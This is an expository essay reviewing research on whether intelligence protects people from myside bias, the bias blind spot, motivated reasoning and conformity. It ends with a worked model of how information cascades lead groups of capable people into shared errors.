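Few people ever have to list arguments for a psychologist, so Stanovich and West (2007), in *Natural Myside Bias Is Independent of Cognitive Ability*, looked at opinions on matters in which people had a personal stake. Smokers, for example, were less likely than non-smokers to acknowledge that second-hand smoke is harmful, and people who had voted for George W. Bush were more likely than John Kerry's voters to think that invading Iraq had made Americans safer. If intelligence reduced myside bias, these gaps would be narrower among more intelligent people.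 Stanovich and West made eight such comparisons in two experiments with 1,484 students and found very little evidence that they were. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, a 2013 review by Stanovich, West and Toplak, counts 15 issues on which their studies had found a gap. The gap was not smaller among the more intelligent half of the students on any of these issues.

These gaps show that at least one side is wrong, but not which side. The opinion may also have come before the habit, since people who doubt that smoke is dangerous may be more willing to start smoking.

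An experiment about dangerous cars largely avoids this problem, because participants did not choose which version they read. Stanovich and West told some American students that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78.4 per cent said the United States should ban its sale. Other students read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, the American car it actually described, and 51.4 per cent supported a ban that Germany was said to be considering. Students above the median in ability favoured their own country's car as much as those below it.

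The 2013 review also describes a study in which students graded other people's arguments about abortion. Experts had judged the arguments roughly equal in quality, but the students gave higher grades to those they agreed with, and the more able students showed this bias just as strongly.

Intelligence does help with such tasks. When the psychologist Paul Klaczynski and his colleagues asked people to criticise flawed experiments, those with higher verbal ability reasoned better, whether or not they liked the experiment's conclusion. But they were just as inclined as others to criticise an experiment more harshly when they disliked its conclusion.

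The review's explanation is that nobody had told participants to set their opinions aside. In the cigarette problem, participants don't have to notice the need to do this, because it is in the instructions. A student grading an essay on abortion has to realise unprompted that their own view might be affecting the grade, and high intelligence seems to help little with that.

The results in *Learning to reason* (Perkins, 2019) fit this explanation. Perkins ran twelve experiments, decades before publishing them in a journal, in which students reasoned in writing about social and political questions. The more intelligent students were somewhat more biased. Fluency may partly explain this, because Perkins had found earlier that intelligent people produce more arguments overall, but that intelligence has much less to do with how many they produce against their own side. (Dan Kahan's experiments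 on "motivated numeracy" test more directly whether skill can make bias worse.) Perkins also ran a four-week course for 37 high-school students that included practice in finding reasons against their own position. Afterwards they paid far more attention to the other side, so they evidently already had the ability to do so.

### How far the student samples can be trusted

Most of the evidence on myside bias comes from university students, whose abilities vary less than those of the general population, and this makes correlations with ability look weaker. Suppose the correlation between ability and myside bias were −0.30 among adults in general, and the spread of ability among students were two-thirds as wide. The correlation among students would be about −0.21, and a study of 112 students would detect it only about 60% of the time.

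Toplak and Stanovich's result could therefore be a false negative. That is a less plausible explanation for the experiments with 1,484 students, although comparing smokers with non-smokers is a less sensitive test than the sample size suggests. The 2013 review acknowledges the problem of range, but points out that several of the correlations were zero, not just low.

For other biases, the student results seem to have understated how much intelligence helps. Anchoring and outcome bias are on Stanovich and West's list of biases uncorrelated with ability, yet both were smaller among the abler adults in Mandel and colleagues' experiment, even though each participant saw only one version of the problem. Mandel and colleagues did not test myside bias, so their data cannot show whether it follows the same pattern. Intelligence seems to give students little or no protection against myside bias, but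 it might give people in general a modest amount.

Actively open-minded thinking is a willingness to look for and take seriously evidence against one's own beliefs. Psychologists measure it by asking people whether they agree with statements such as that one should disregard evidence that conflicts with established beliefs. In the 2007 experiments, thinking dispositions of this kind mattered about as little for myside bias as intelligence did, although one would expect open-minded people to show less of it. *The Elusive Search for Individual Differences in Myside Thinking* (2022) reaches the same conclusion from later research, and adds that people who are very biased on one issue are not necessarily biased on another. It suggests that the strength of the bias depends more on the belief than on the person who holds it.

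Stanovich uses findings like these to argue that intelligence and rationality are different things. He and his colleagues define rationality as having appropriate goals, acting sensibly in light of one's goals and beliefs, and holding beliefs that fit the evidence. Intelligence tests measure some of the abilities this requires, but not whether people use them unprompted. Burgoyne treats it as an open question whether the two are distinct, since scores on intelligence and rationality tests are correlated and both kinds of test consist of unfamiliar problems. Both positions have some merit, because a total score over many bias tasks depends partly on intelligence, but a high total does little to predict how someone will treat evidence against a cherished opinion.

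### The bias blind spot

People who know they are biased can at least ask someone else to check their work. But most people think they are less biased than others, a tendency known as the bias blind spot. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), West, Meserve and Stanovich described seven biases to university students and asked them to rate how prone they and the average student were to each. The difference between the two ratings measured the blind spot.

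The researchers compared it with four other measures. One was the students' self-reported scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Another was the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. (If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10.) The other two were questionnaires about open-minded thinking and enjoyment of mental effort.

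All four correlated positively with the blind spot. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* (2012), a LessWrong discussion among people who had read the paper, gives the correlations in the first study as between 0.10 and 0.26, which is weak. Of two students picked at random, the one with the higher score would have the larger blind spot 53 to 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

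The discussion began because the journalist Jonah Lehrer had written about the paper in the *New Yorker* under the headline "Why Smart People Are Stupid" and gave readers the impression that intelligent people are more prone to bias in general. The paper states twice that most cognitive biases are smaller in people of higher ability, and only the blind spot was larger in the more able students. Students with higher SAT scores did slightly better on three of its nine questions testing actual bias, including one on myside bias.

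A student who claims to be less biased than average may be right, though not everyone can be. West, Meserve and Stanovich, however, mostly chose biases that ability does not reduce, and found that students who considered themselves less biased generally were not. Still, an intelligent student who knows that intelligence helps with most kinds of mistake could reasonably guess that it helps with these too. One participant in the discussion suggested repeating the study with a sentence added to each description saying that smart people are just as likely to have the bias. If the correlation then disappeared, the students' error would have been a reasonable guess about unfamiliar biases.

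Later studies disagree about whether the correlation is positive. Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues developed a 14-item scale in *Bias Blind Spot* (2015) and gave it to 661 American online workers. About 85 per cent had a blind spot, and only one person clearly showed the opposite tendency. In an earlier sample, scores taken eight days apart had a correlation of 0.80, so the scale gave stable results, but the scores had little relation to intelligence.

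| Study | Measure of ability | Participants | Correlation with blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| West, Meserve and Stanovich, first study | SAT, reflection test and two questionnaires | 482 for the SAT | +0.10 to +0.26 |
| Scopelliti and colleagues | Reported verbal SAT | 248 | +0.10 |
| Scopelliti and colleagues | Reported maths SAT | 248 | −0.13 |
| Scopelliti and colleagues | Reflection test, 12 questions | 101 | −0.23 |
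| Mandel and colleagues, first experiment | Ability test, 8 questions | 653 | +0.20 |
| Mandel and colleagues, second experiment | Ability test, 10 questions | 404 | +0.20 |

Scopelliti and colleagues also gave 100 people six tests of decision-making skill, such as resisting sunk costs and judging the limits of their own knowledge. None of the six correlated significantly with the blind spot, so people who think they are less biased than others are not unusually good or bad at making decisions.

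People with larger blind spots take less advice. In another of the studies, 178 people estimated the weights of household objects, saw someone else's guess, and could revise their own. A person who moves from 10 pounds to 13 after seeing a guess of 20 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. Those with larger blind spots gave it less weight on average, so the other guess could do less to cancel errors in their own. A majority that ignores a lone dissenter may also have a blind spot, though critics sometimes accuse the dissenter of having one.

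The conflicting correlations now seem unlikely to come from the choice of biases. Mandel and colleagues thought they might, because West's team had tested mistakes in reasoning and Scopelliti's had tested mostly social biases, such as stereotyping. But the first experiment by Mandel's team used Scopelliti's items and still found a positive correlation. It also used an ability test, whereas both earlier teams had relied on self-reported SAT scores.

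The positive correlation arose differently in Mandel and colleagues' two experiments. In the first, more able participants rated themselves as less biased than other participants rated themselves, but everyone rated the average person about the same. In the second, more able participants rated themselves no differently from how others rated themselves, but rated the average person as more biased than others did. Differences in actual bias did not explain the correlation.

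Mandel and colleagues suspect that the blind spot is partly a product of how researchers ask about it. Participants read that psychologists have found a certain bias in people, and then rate how biased the average person is. A high rating may just repeat what they have read, whereas the description contains nothing about them personally. In the first experiment, 74 per cent of participants rated others above the midpoint of the scale, and 50 per cent rated themselves above it. An older study by Emily Pronin and colleagues found that people generally rate their own parents as no more biased than themselves, which is hard to reconcile with a special blindness about oneself. So it remains uncertain whether intelligent people have a larger blind spot, but there is no good evidence that they have a much smaller one.

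### When an individual bias becomes a group error

If intelligence does not reduce a bias, members of an intelligent group will be as biased, on average, as members of any other group. But the bias will distort the group's average judgement only if members mostly lean the same way. The students who judged the dangerous cars mostly leaned the same way because they were in the same country.

Suppose everyone leans by an amount m towards the side they already favour, and a proportion p of the group favours one side while the rest favour the other. The group's average bias is then

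pm − (1 − p)m = (2p − 1)m

This is zero if opinion is evenly split, 0.8m if 90 per cent are on one side, and m if everybody is. Replacing the members with more intelligent people who hold the same opinions would reduce m if the bias were outcome bias, but m would probably stay about the same if it were myside bias.

In a profession, p may be close to 1. Suppose 20 surgeons review a trial of an operation that 18 of them regularly perform and believe in. Each of the 18 is a little too forgiving of the trial's flaws if it favours the operation, and a little too severe if it does not. The two sceptics have the opposite bias, but are too few to offset the other 18. *The Elusive Search for Individual Differences in Myside Thinking* proposes that the strength of a myside bias depends mainly on the belief. If so, people who share a belief may also be biased by similar amounts.

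Other biases push people's errors in the same direction for different reasons. A shared anchor pulls everyone's estimates toward it, and knowing that a patient died tends to make everyone on a hospital board judge the doctor's decision too harshly.

People may also choose a profession because of what they already believe. Few people who think psychoanalysis is worthless train for years to become psychoanalysts. However high the entry standards are, most of those who meet them will have thought psychoanalysis was worthwhile before they started training.

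## Whether skilled reasoners are better at defending what they want to believe

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by a wish to reach a particular conclusion. It requires arguments for that conclusion, and clever people are good at producing arguments. Intelligence might therefore make myside bias worse by helping people defend what they already want to believe.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, used this idea to explain why Americans keep disagreeing about matters such as global warming and gun control when good evidence is easy to find. They proposed that people read such evidence in whatever way keeps them in good standing with their own group. An ordinary voter's opinion about global warming has no noticeable effect on the climate, but the wrong opinion can lose the voter the trust of friends, and sometimes work. Able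 people face the same incentives and are better equipped to act on them, so they would look hard for flaws in evidence that threatens their side and accept welcome evidence with little scrutiny. If the disagreement arose instead because many people don't understand the evidence, those who do should disagree less.

The theory covers only questions on which a person's opinion has come to signal which group they belong to. Americans do not split along political lines over whether antibiotics work against bacterial infections, and on questions like that Kahan and colleagues expect better reasoners to hold more accurate beliefs.

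### The skin cream and the gun ban

In 2013 the researchers gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and then a single problem about a fictional study. In one version, the study tested a new cream on people with a skin rash. Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't.

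| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 223 out of 298 (74.8 per cent) got better, compared with 107 out of 128 (83.6 per cent) of those who went without it. The researchers had chosen the numbers so that both of the usual shortcuts would wrongly suggest that the cream works. One shortcut is to compare along the top row, where 223 users got better and only 75 got worse. The other is to compare down the first column, where 223 people got better with the cream and 107 without it, which ignores the fact that many more people used the cream than went without.

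A second version swapped the column headings, so the data indicated that the cream worked. The other two versions used the same four numbers for cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, with columns for whether crime had gone up or down. Each participant saw only one version.

Across all four versions, 59 per cent of participants got the answer wrong. In the skin-cream versions, numeracy helped a great deal and politics made no difference. The most numerate tenth were right 75 per cent of the time in those versions but only 57 per cent of the time in the gun versions, where the mistakes followed political lines. The next table compares people who got seven numeracy questions right with people who got three. It gives the difference, in percentage points, in their chance of reading the gun data correctly, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

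| | Data favour their own side | Data favour the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | +32 | +11 |
| Conservative Republicans | +21 | +3 |

Only the gains in the first column are clearly distinguishable from chance. The gap between the two sides was therefore wider among more numerate people. In that group, people whose side the data favoured were 45 points more likely than people on the other side to interpret the data correctly, compared with 25 points among the less numerate.

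Kahan and colleagues attribute this to the misleading shortcuts. When the data favour someone's side, the first impression is that they favour the other side, so the person looks again, and someone who is good with numbers finds the mistake. When the first impression is welcome, numerate and less numerate people alike stop there. The less numerate cannot simply have been picking their party's answer, because then they would have done as well as the numerate whenever that answer was correct.

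When reasoning about guns, more numerate people were at least as accurate as less numerate people in all four comparisons. Averaged over both kinds of data, their advantage was 12 points among conservatives and over 20 among liberals. They made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes favoured their own side. The estimated 20-point growth in the gap has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true growth could have been as little as 4 points.

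### Attempts to repeat the result

Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, list four successful replications of the motivated numeracy effect. Kahan and Peters ran one themselves, with 1,596 people. Another team tested 1,347 people on several controversial issues, and a third found the effect among 504 Australians who read about climate change.

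Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, reported an early failure to replicate the finding, but they had tested only 55 people. In emails reprinted in the blog post *Failure of failure to replicate*, Kahan objected that the participants were too few, and too similar in politics and numeracy, to test his result. Sloman replied that each participant had solved more problems and that the data showed the opposite pattern, though he admitted to having few conservatives. Kahan had the stronger argument, because the claim is about how much a gap between two political groups changes with numeracy, and measuring a difference between differences requires a large and varied sample.

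His objection also applies in part to Connor and colleagues' own study. They divided 746 people, mostly British, between the skin-cream problem and one about whether stricter entry rules for immigrants increased or reduced radicalisation. Politics affected how people read the immigration data, but no more among the numerate than among others. The team had planned to recruit 1,600 people but ran out of money. Participants got an average of 5.4 of the seven numeracy questions right, so the test could not distinguish well between good and excellent reasoners. Unlike Kahan's participants, everyone had also spent about ten minutes researching the topic beforehand.

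Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, committed to their analysis in advance. Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, call that study a high-powered but unsuccessful replication, even though three of them had worked on it. Others call its results mixed.

Those others include Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, who set out to meet Kahan's objections in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023). They recruited 2,355 people from a panel randomly sampled to represent the US population, which one of the original researchers had already agreed was representative enough. Each participant read about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation, with the same four numbers as the original study.

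Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data favoured their side. But the same increase in numeracy raised accuracy almost equally, by 11.1 points when the data favoured a person's side and by 11.0 when they did not. On gun control the original pattern was reversed, with a partisan gap of about 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 in the more numerate half. Fewer than 500 people read about guns, so this reversal could be chance. The results on taxation came closest to the original pattern, but that could also be chance.

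This is better evidence than the original experiment because the sample was twice as large and the result held on average across five topics. It suggests that numeracy probably does not widen the partisan gap in general, though it could still do so on a particular topic.

Some of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from using the same term for different findings. Connor and colleagues write that they reproduced "the motivated numeracy effect", meaning that politics affected how people read numbers. They found no sign that this effect grows with numeracy, which was Kahan's distinctive claim. Even the weaker effect does not appear on every topic. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people similar data about masks, vaccines and lockdowns in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, and Democrats and Republicans did about equally well.

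### Evidence from other tasks

Reading a table of four numbers is a narrow test of reasoning, and three studies from 2026 used broader ones. In *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) asked 504 people in the United Kingdom to judge news messages on political and other topics. They measured cognitive reflection (the habit of questioning a tempting first answer) and inhibitory control (the ability to hold back an automatic response). Both probably had little to do with motivated reasoning. On political topics, cognitive reflection was more likely to be associated with slightly less motivated reasoning than with slightly more, and the results for inhibitory control were inconclusive.

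Two experiments in *Do individuals selectively apply their scientific reasoning ability* (2026) tested something closer to what experts do in public. Participants told others about flawed scientific evidence that either supported or contradicted their own beliefs. Skilled reasoners' accounts favoured their own beliefs, but no more than those of less skilled reasoners, and were generally more accurate and more open about the evidence. If skilled reasoners had used their ability selectively, they would have been more inclined than others to expose the flaws in unwelcome evidence and pass over those in welcome evidence.

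The third study gives Kahan's hypothesis some support. Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, gave people in Austria, Germany and the UK a difficult news quiz about immigration, climate change, inequality and science. The science questions mixed public health with controversial and conspiratorial claims. After answering, participants saw an informative but sometimes wrong report on each item and could change their answers.

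People who scored higher on an intelligence test or had more education judged the news more accurately overall, including items that contradicted their views. Everyone's answers were still biased towards what they already thought. This bias was large, and only the gap between people very low and people very high in both intelligence and education affected accuracy as much. Across the four topics combined, ability did not change the size of the bias.

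On science, more educated people leaned further towards their own views, and in the second round people with higher intelligence scores were more inclined to keep answers that suited them when the report disagreed. Cefala and colleagues note that on this topic education goes together with stronger opinions. That is a simpler explanation of the education result than selective use of skill, because people with stronger opinions would lean further whatever their ability. The researchers also speculate that experts may be especially attached to conclusions that fit their identity, but they did not study experts.

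In most of these studies, able people were more accurate than everyone else but about as one-sided. The evidence supports the conclusion that ability does not reliably protect people from motivated reasoning, but not the stronger claim that ability usually makes it worse.

### Wanting a conclusion or expecting it

"Motivated" may be the wrong word for some of these results. A liberal who wants a gun ban to work usually also expects it to work, and a reasonable person should be more suspicious of a result they did not expect. A doctor repeats a blood test if the result is almost impossible but accepts a plausible result, even if she has no preference between them.

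The same rule can produce Kahan's pattern even when nobody wants to reach a particular conclusion. Suppose Dana and Evan each know that their quick reading of a table is right 70 per cent of the time, and both glance at one that seems to show that crime rose after a gun ban. Before looking, Dana thought the odds were 4 to 1 that the study would find a fall in crime. Her quick reading shifts the odds towards a rise by a factor of 7/3, so the odds that the table really shows a fall are now 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7 to 1. She has good reason to look again. Evan had thought the odds were 4 to 1 in favour of a rise. For him, the odds that his first reading was right are now 4 × 7/3, or about 9 to 1, so he moves on.

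If the table really shows a fall and both are good with numbers, Dana will discover her mistake and Evan will not. If both are bad with numbers, Dana will miss the mistake even when she looks again, and the two will give the same wrong answer. The gap between their answers therefore grows with numeracy, although both have treated the evidence impartially.

Kahan's own data contain a hint that expectations matter. Participants of average politics and numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to read the gun data correctly when the data showed that a ban had increased crime than when they showed a decrease. The researchers had not predicted this, and suggest that many people of all political views expected a ban to fail. Party loyalty could not easily explain an expectation shared by supporters of both parties.

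Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the influence of politics from that of prior beliefs by asking participants what they already believed about the policy's effects. When the analysis included both, people were 8.1 points more likely to be right if the data suited their politics and 6.1 points more likely if the data matched their prior beliefs. So politics seems to have an effect that prior beliefs don't explain. But a short survey measures beliefs imperfectly, and some of the effect attributed to politics may come from beliefs the survey missed.

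An experiment could do better by randomly assigning which result participants want. Researchers could invent a cream, promise half of the participants a bonus if the study data show that it works, and pay everyone for reading the data correctly. Random assignment would give both halves the same expectations on average, so any consistent difference in their readings would have to come from wanting the bonus. If the difference were larger among numerate people, that would be good evidence for selective use of ability. However, a small bonus may not influence people as much as loyalty to their friends or their party.

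The economist Michael Thaler has used another design, with real political questions. Participants first estimate a figure, such as a crime rate, by giving a number they think is as likely to be too high as too low. A source that may or may not be reliable then tells them that the true figure is higher, or that it is lower. Because they consider the two messages equally plausible, neither should make the source seem more trustworthy. If they trust the source more when its message is politically welcome, their prior expectations can't fully explain the difference.

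Members of a like-minded group can all make the same error, whether they want a conclusion or merely expect it, because they will all recheck the same results and accept the rest.

### When a whole group wants the same answer

The dispute about numeracy matters more for groups than for individuals. Suppose each member of a large group decides what a data set shows, and the group adopts the majority's reading. Half of the data sets favour one political side and half the other, and members' mistakes are otherwise independent. The table uses invented figures for two kinds of skilled person, one resembling the pattern Kahan and colleagues found and the other the pattern Stagnaro and colleagues found.

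| How skill works | Right when data are welcome | Right when data are unwelcome | Majority in a like-minded group | Majority in an evenly mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps mainly with welcome data | 80% | 30% | Right on about half of the data sets | Right on nearly all |
| Helps equally with both | 65% | 55% | Right on nearly all | Right on nearly all |

In a mixed group of the first kind, 55 per cent of members read any given data set correctly, which is enough for a reliable majority. If everyone is on the same side, only 30 per cent read unwelcome data correctly, and the majority is almost always wrong about it. Members of the second kind also favour their own side, by 10 points, but enough of them read unwelcome data correctly for the majority to be right. So if Stagnaro and colleagues are correct, raising ability can sometimes make the majority right even in a like-minded group,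 but not when the evidence is so hard that skilled people still usually misread unwelcome data.

How often capable people all want the same answer depends on the motive. Career interests can make a whole field want the same answer, because specialists in a technique all lose grants and standing if it turns out to be useless. But rivals within the field gain by proving each other wrong, so they want different answers to most of its particular disputes. Ideology gives a group a shared preference only if its members have similar politics. Loyalty favours whatever the group already believes, so it can reinforce almost any error. Wanting a reputation for accuracy works against all of these motives, especially where mistakes come to light quickly.

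Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) trained an algorithm to predict economists' politics, as measured by campaign donations and petitions, from the text of their academic articles. It worked even within narrow fields of research. This alone does not show bias, because left-wing and right-wing economists may ask different questions.

If researchers answered the same question differently according to their politics, that would be more telling. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reanalysed a project in which 158 social scientists in 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Their teams' 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

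The estimates averaged 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. The gap of 0.033 between the two extremes is small, but it grew to 0.085 when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines and experience. A gap of 0.085 is about the same as moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the adjusted estimates.

The difference came largely from choices that looked reasonable. For example, a team could measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad or by each year's net arrivals, and could combine attitudes to jobs, health and other programmes into one score or analyse them separately. Five such choices accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. Borjas and Breznau could not observe how the teams made these choices, but they suggest that researchers may stop looking once they find a result that makes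 a good story. Some participants did something similar with the gun data when they stopped at a welcome first impression.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argue that the result depends on how Borjas and Breznau classified the teams' disciplines. The adjustment compares teams within the same category, so a team alone in its category drops out. This happened to four teams whose results contradicted the ideology hypothesis, and when Auspurg and Brüderl restored them, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They call the classification a coding error. Borjas and Breznau (2026) deny this in their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, and stand by their conclusions.

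Both sides tried many versions of the analysis. Borjas and Breznau found an effect in 88 per cent of 883 versions, using a lenient threshold for significance. Auspurg and Brüderl found one in only 3 of 84, according to their comment as quoted in *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. These counts do not settle much, because each side chose which versions to include. Whichever side is right about the coding, the study is weak evidence that ideology affected the estimates, because only nine of the 71 teams were anti-immigration, the unadjusted gap was small, and the result changes when four teams are put back.

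Experiments that vary a study's conclusion at random avoid the problem of adjustment. Borjas and Breznau describe one in which Norwegian researchers rated a fictitious study of relations between majority and minority groups. The research design was the same in every version, but researchers who read a left-liberal conclusion rated the design more highly on average. They may have wanted that conclusion to be true or found it more plausible, but either way a panel of such reviewers would tend to miss the same mistakes.

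The immigration teams had more varied views. If Borjas and Breznau's adjusted estimates are right and the moderate teams were neutral, each of the 31 pro-immigration teams had an upward bias of 0.027, and each of the nine anti-immigration teams had a downward bias of 0.057. The average over all 71 teams would then be only about 0.005 too high. Without the nine anti-immigration teams, it would be about 0.014 too high, almost three times as much.

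## Conformity and copying among capable people

People who have no stake in a conclusion can still make the same error because they know what others have answered. Some go along to avoid disapproval, and some because the others may know better. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) calls the first normative influence and the second informational influence, following Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard. A junior doctor who thinks a diagnosis is wrong but keeps quiet in front of the consultant is under normative influence. If she changes her mind because the consultant has seen many more cases, the influence is informational. A secret ballot would reveal her doubts only in the first case, because in the second she no longer has any.

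In 1955 Deutsch and Gerard compared people who could see the rest of their group with people who exchanged answers anonymously. People in both conditions conformed, but the anonymous ones did so much less. Fear of disapproval therefore seems to explain part of conformity, though not all of it.

### Going along with a majority

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a reference line. The task was easy, but the other six to eight people in the room were working for Asch, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the real participant's turn. The 123 real participants answered wrongly on 36.8 per cent of those trials, according to *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023). Across 44 later studies that closely copied Asch's design, the average was 25 per cent.

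Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern and analysed the answers of 202 of them. Each participant sat with five confederates and judged ten sets of lines. On six of these sets, the confederates agreed on a wrong answer. Participants who received only a fixed fee were wrong on 33 per cent of those sets, while those who earned an extra Swiss franc for each correct answer were wrong on 25 per cent. When the confederates answered correctly, almost nobody made a mistake.

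People who are paid for correct answers can lose money by going along just to fit in, so payment should reduce normative conformity. But it also gives them more reason to treat other people's answers as evidence, especially when the question is hard. An earlier study that Franzen and Mader describe found both effects. Its 90 participants had to identify people they had seen, and the chance of a $20 prize halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was difficult. The sample was small, but a later online experiment with 391 people also found that payment increased conformity. Participants answered trivia questions with the most popular answer on display, and they chose that answer more often when a correct answer earned them money.

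The Bern participants also answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics, after hearing most of the confederates give the same answer. When the confederates said that trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of participants agreed, compared with 29 per cent when the confederates said unions should not. The gap averaged 38 percentage points over the five questions. Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38 per cent, but it is not comparable with the 33 per cent for lines, because it is the difference between two groups who heard opposite answers, and nobody had asked either group for its opinion beforehand. If no one contradicted the confederates on purpose, about 38 per cent of answers depended on which answer the confederates gave.

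The experiment could not show whether these participants had changed their minds or only their answers. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) covers 48 articles published since 2004, including some experiments that compared changes of mind with changes of answer. In one, 170 students discussed torture online. They conformed more in public than in private, but the majority still influenced the opinions they gave afterwards. In another, 241 students took part in mock jury deliberations, and those who changed their votes had also partly changed their assessment of the evidence.

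Among the Bern participants, higher intelligence was not clearly linked to less conformity. Franzen and Mader measured intelligence with a short version of the Hagen Matrices Test, six puzzles in which participants choose the missing symbol in a nine-field pattern from eight options. Scores had no statistically significant relationship with how often participants conformed. Among men, each additional puzzle solved was associated with 0.27 fewer conforming answers out of six, but the difference between men and women could easily have arisen by chance. Six puzzles are a crude measure, and the participants were mostly students, so the study could have missed a modest protective effect of intelligence.

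Older studies do not settle the question. One found that more competent people conformed less, but it measured competence by the impression they had made on the research staff. Of two studies that used schoolchildren's academic records, one found that high achievers conformed less and the other found no relationship. Capuano and Chekroun note that people tend to believe they are less conformist than their peers. This belief resembles the bias blind spot.

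In Asch's experiments, the confederates gave wrong answers because he had instructed them to. Real groups seldom begin with a unanimous majority that is wrong about something obvious. But on hard questions, the first few people to answer can easily be wrong, and those who answer later may have good reason to follow them.

### Information cascades

In an information cascade, people rationally follow earlier choices and stop revealing their own evidence. The economist Abhijit Banerjee described the idea in 1992, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) described it independently. In both models, people decide one after another, and each sees what earlier people chose but not why.

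Imagine doctors deciding, one after another, whether to prescribe a new drug that is as likely to work as not. Each has private evidence from her own patients, which points the right way two times in three. The doctors are equally able, they all want to be right, and none of them minds disagreeing with a colleague.

The first doctor follows her own evidence, so her choice reveals what it was. If the second doctor's evidence agrees with the first doctor's choice, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and he tosses a coin. Write p for the probability that one doctor's evidence is right, and suppose the drug works. Then the first two doctors' choices have these probabilities:

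both prescribe: p² + p(1 − p)/2 = 5/9

neither prescribes: (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)/2 = 2/9

only one prescribes: p(1 − p) = 2/9

Suppose both have prescribed the drug, and the third doctor's own patients did badly. Two prescriptions have a probability of 5/9 if the drug works and 2/9 if it doesn't, so they make the odds 5 to 2 that it works. Her own evidence favours the opposite conclusion by 2 to 1, which brings the odds down to 5 to 4. Those odds still favour the drug, so she prescribes it. She would also have prescribed it if her patients had done well, so the fourth doctor learns nothing from her choice. He starts from the same odds of 5 to 2 and prescribes the drug however his own patients did, as does everyone after him.

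If the first two doctors made different choices, their evidence must have conflicted, and the third doctor starts afresh as if she were the first. The line therefore proceeds in pairs until two doctors in a pair agree. The probability that it settles on the wrong choice is

(2/9) / (2/9 + 5/9) = 2/7

or about 29 per cent. One doctor who relied on her own evidence would be wrong 33 per cent of the time, so an endless line of colleagues is hardly any improvement. For other values of p, the probability of settling on the wrong choice is (1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. The table compares this with what would happen if the doctors showed one another their evidence and went with the majority.

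| Each doctor's evidence is right | One doctor is wrong | A long line settles on the wrong choice | Three doctors who share evidence are wrong | Eleven doctors who share evidence are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times in 3 | 33% | 29% | 26% | 12% |
| 8 times in 10 | 20% | 14% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 9 times in 10 | 10% | 6% | 2.8% | 0.03% |

Able people presumably have better evidence, which makes a wrong cascade less likely, but more of that evidence goes unused. Their choices are more worth following, so others stop using their own evidence sooner. When each doctor's evidence is right two times in three, 78 per cent of lines have settled after only two doctors, and a long line is wrong a little over twice as often as eleven doctors who share their evidence. When the evidence is right nine times in ten, 91 per cent of lines have settled after two doctors, and a long line is wrong about 200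 times as often as eleven who share their evidence.

No doctor in the line has made a mistake in reasoning. Once a cascade has begun, a doctor who follows it is wrong two times in seven, while one who ignored it and relied on her own evidence would be wrong one time in three. But later doctors learn nothing from her choice if she follows the cascade, whereas they would have learned something if she had relied on her own evidence. An outsider who sees a thousand doctors prescribing the drug has odds of only 5 to 2 that it works. The extra doctors add almost no information, just as adding more correlated judges soon stops increasing their effective number.

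A cascade can also break easily, because it rests on so little evidence. Suppose that after a thousand prescriptions one doctor publishes her unfavourable results. The odds that the drug works fall from 5:2 to 5:4, and the next doctor whose own patients did badly will stop prescribing it. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity enforced by punishing dissenters, which survives small shocks. However, doctors will change course this readily only if they realise how little evidence the cascade rests on. Those who mistake a thousand prescriptions for a thousand independent opinions will probably dismiss the published results.

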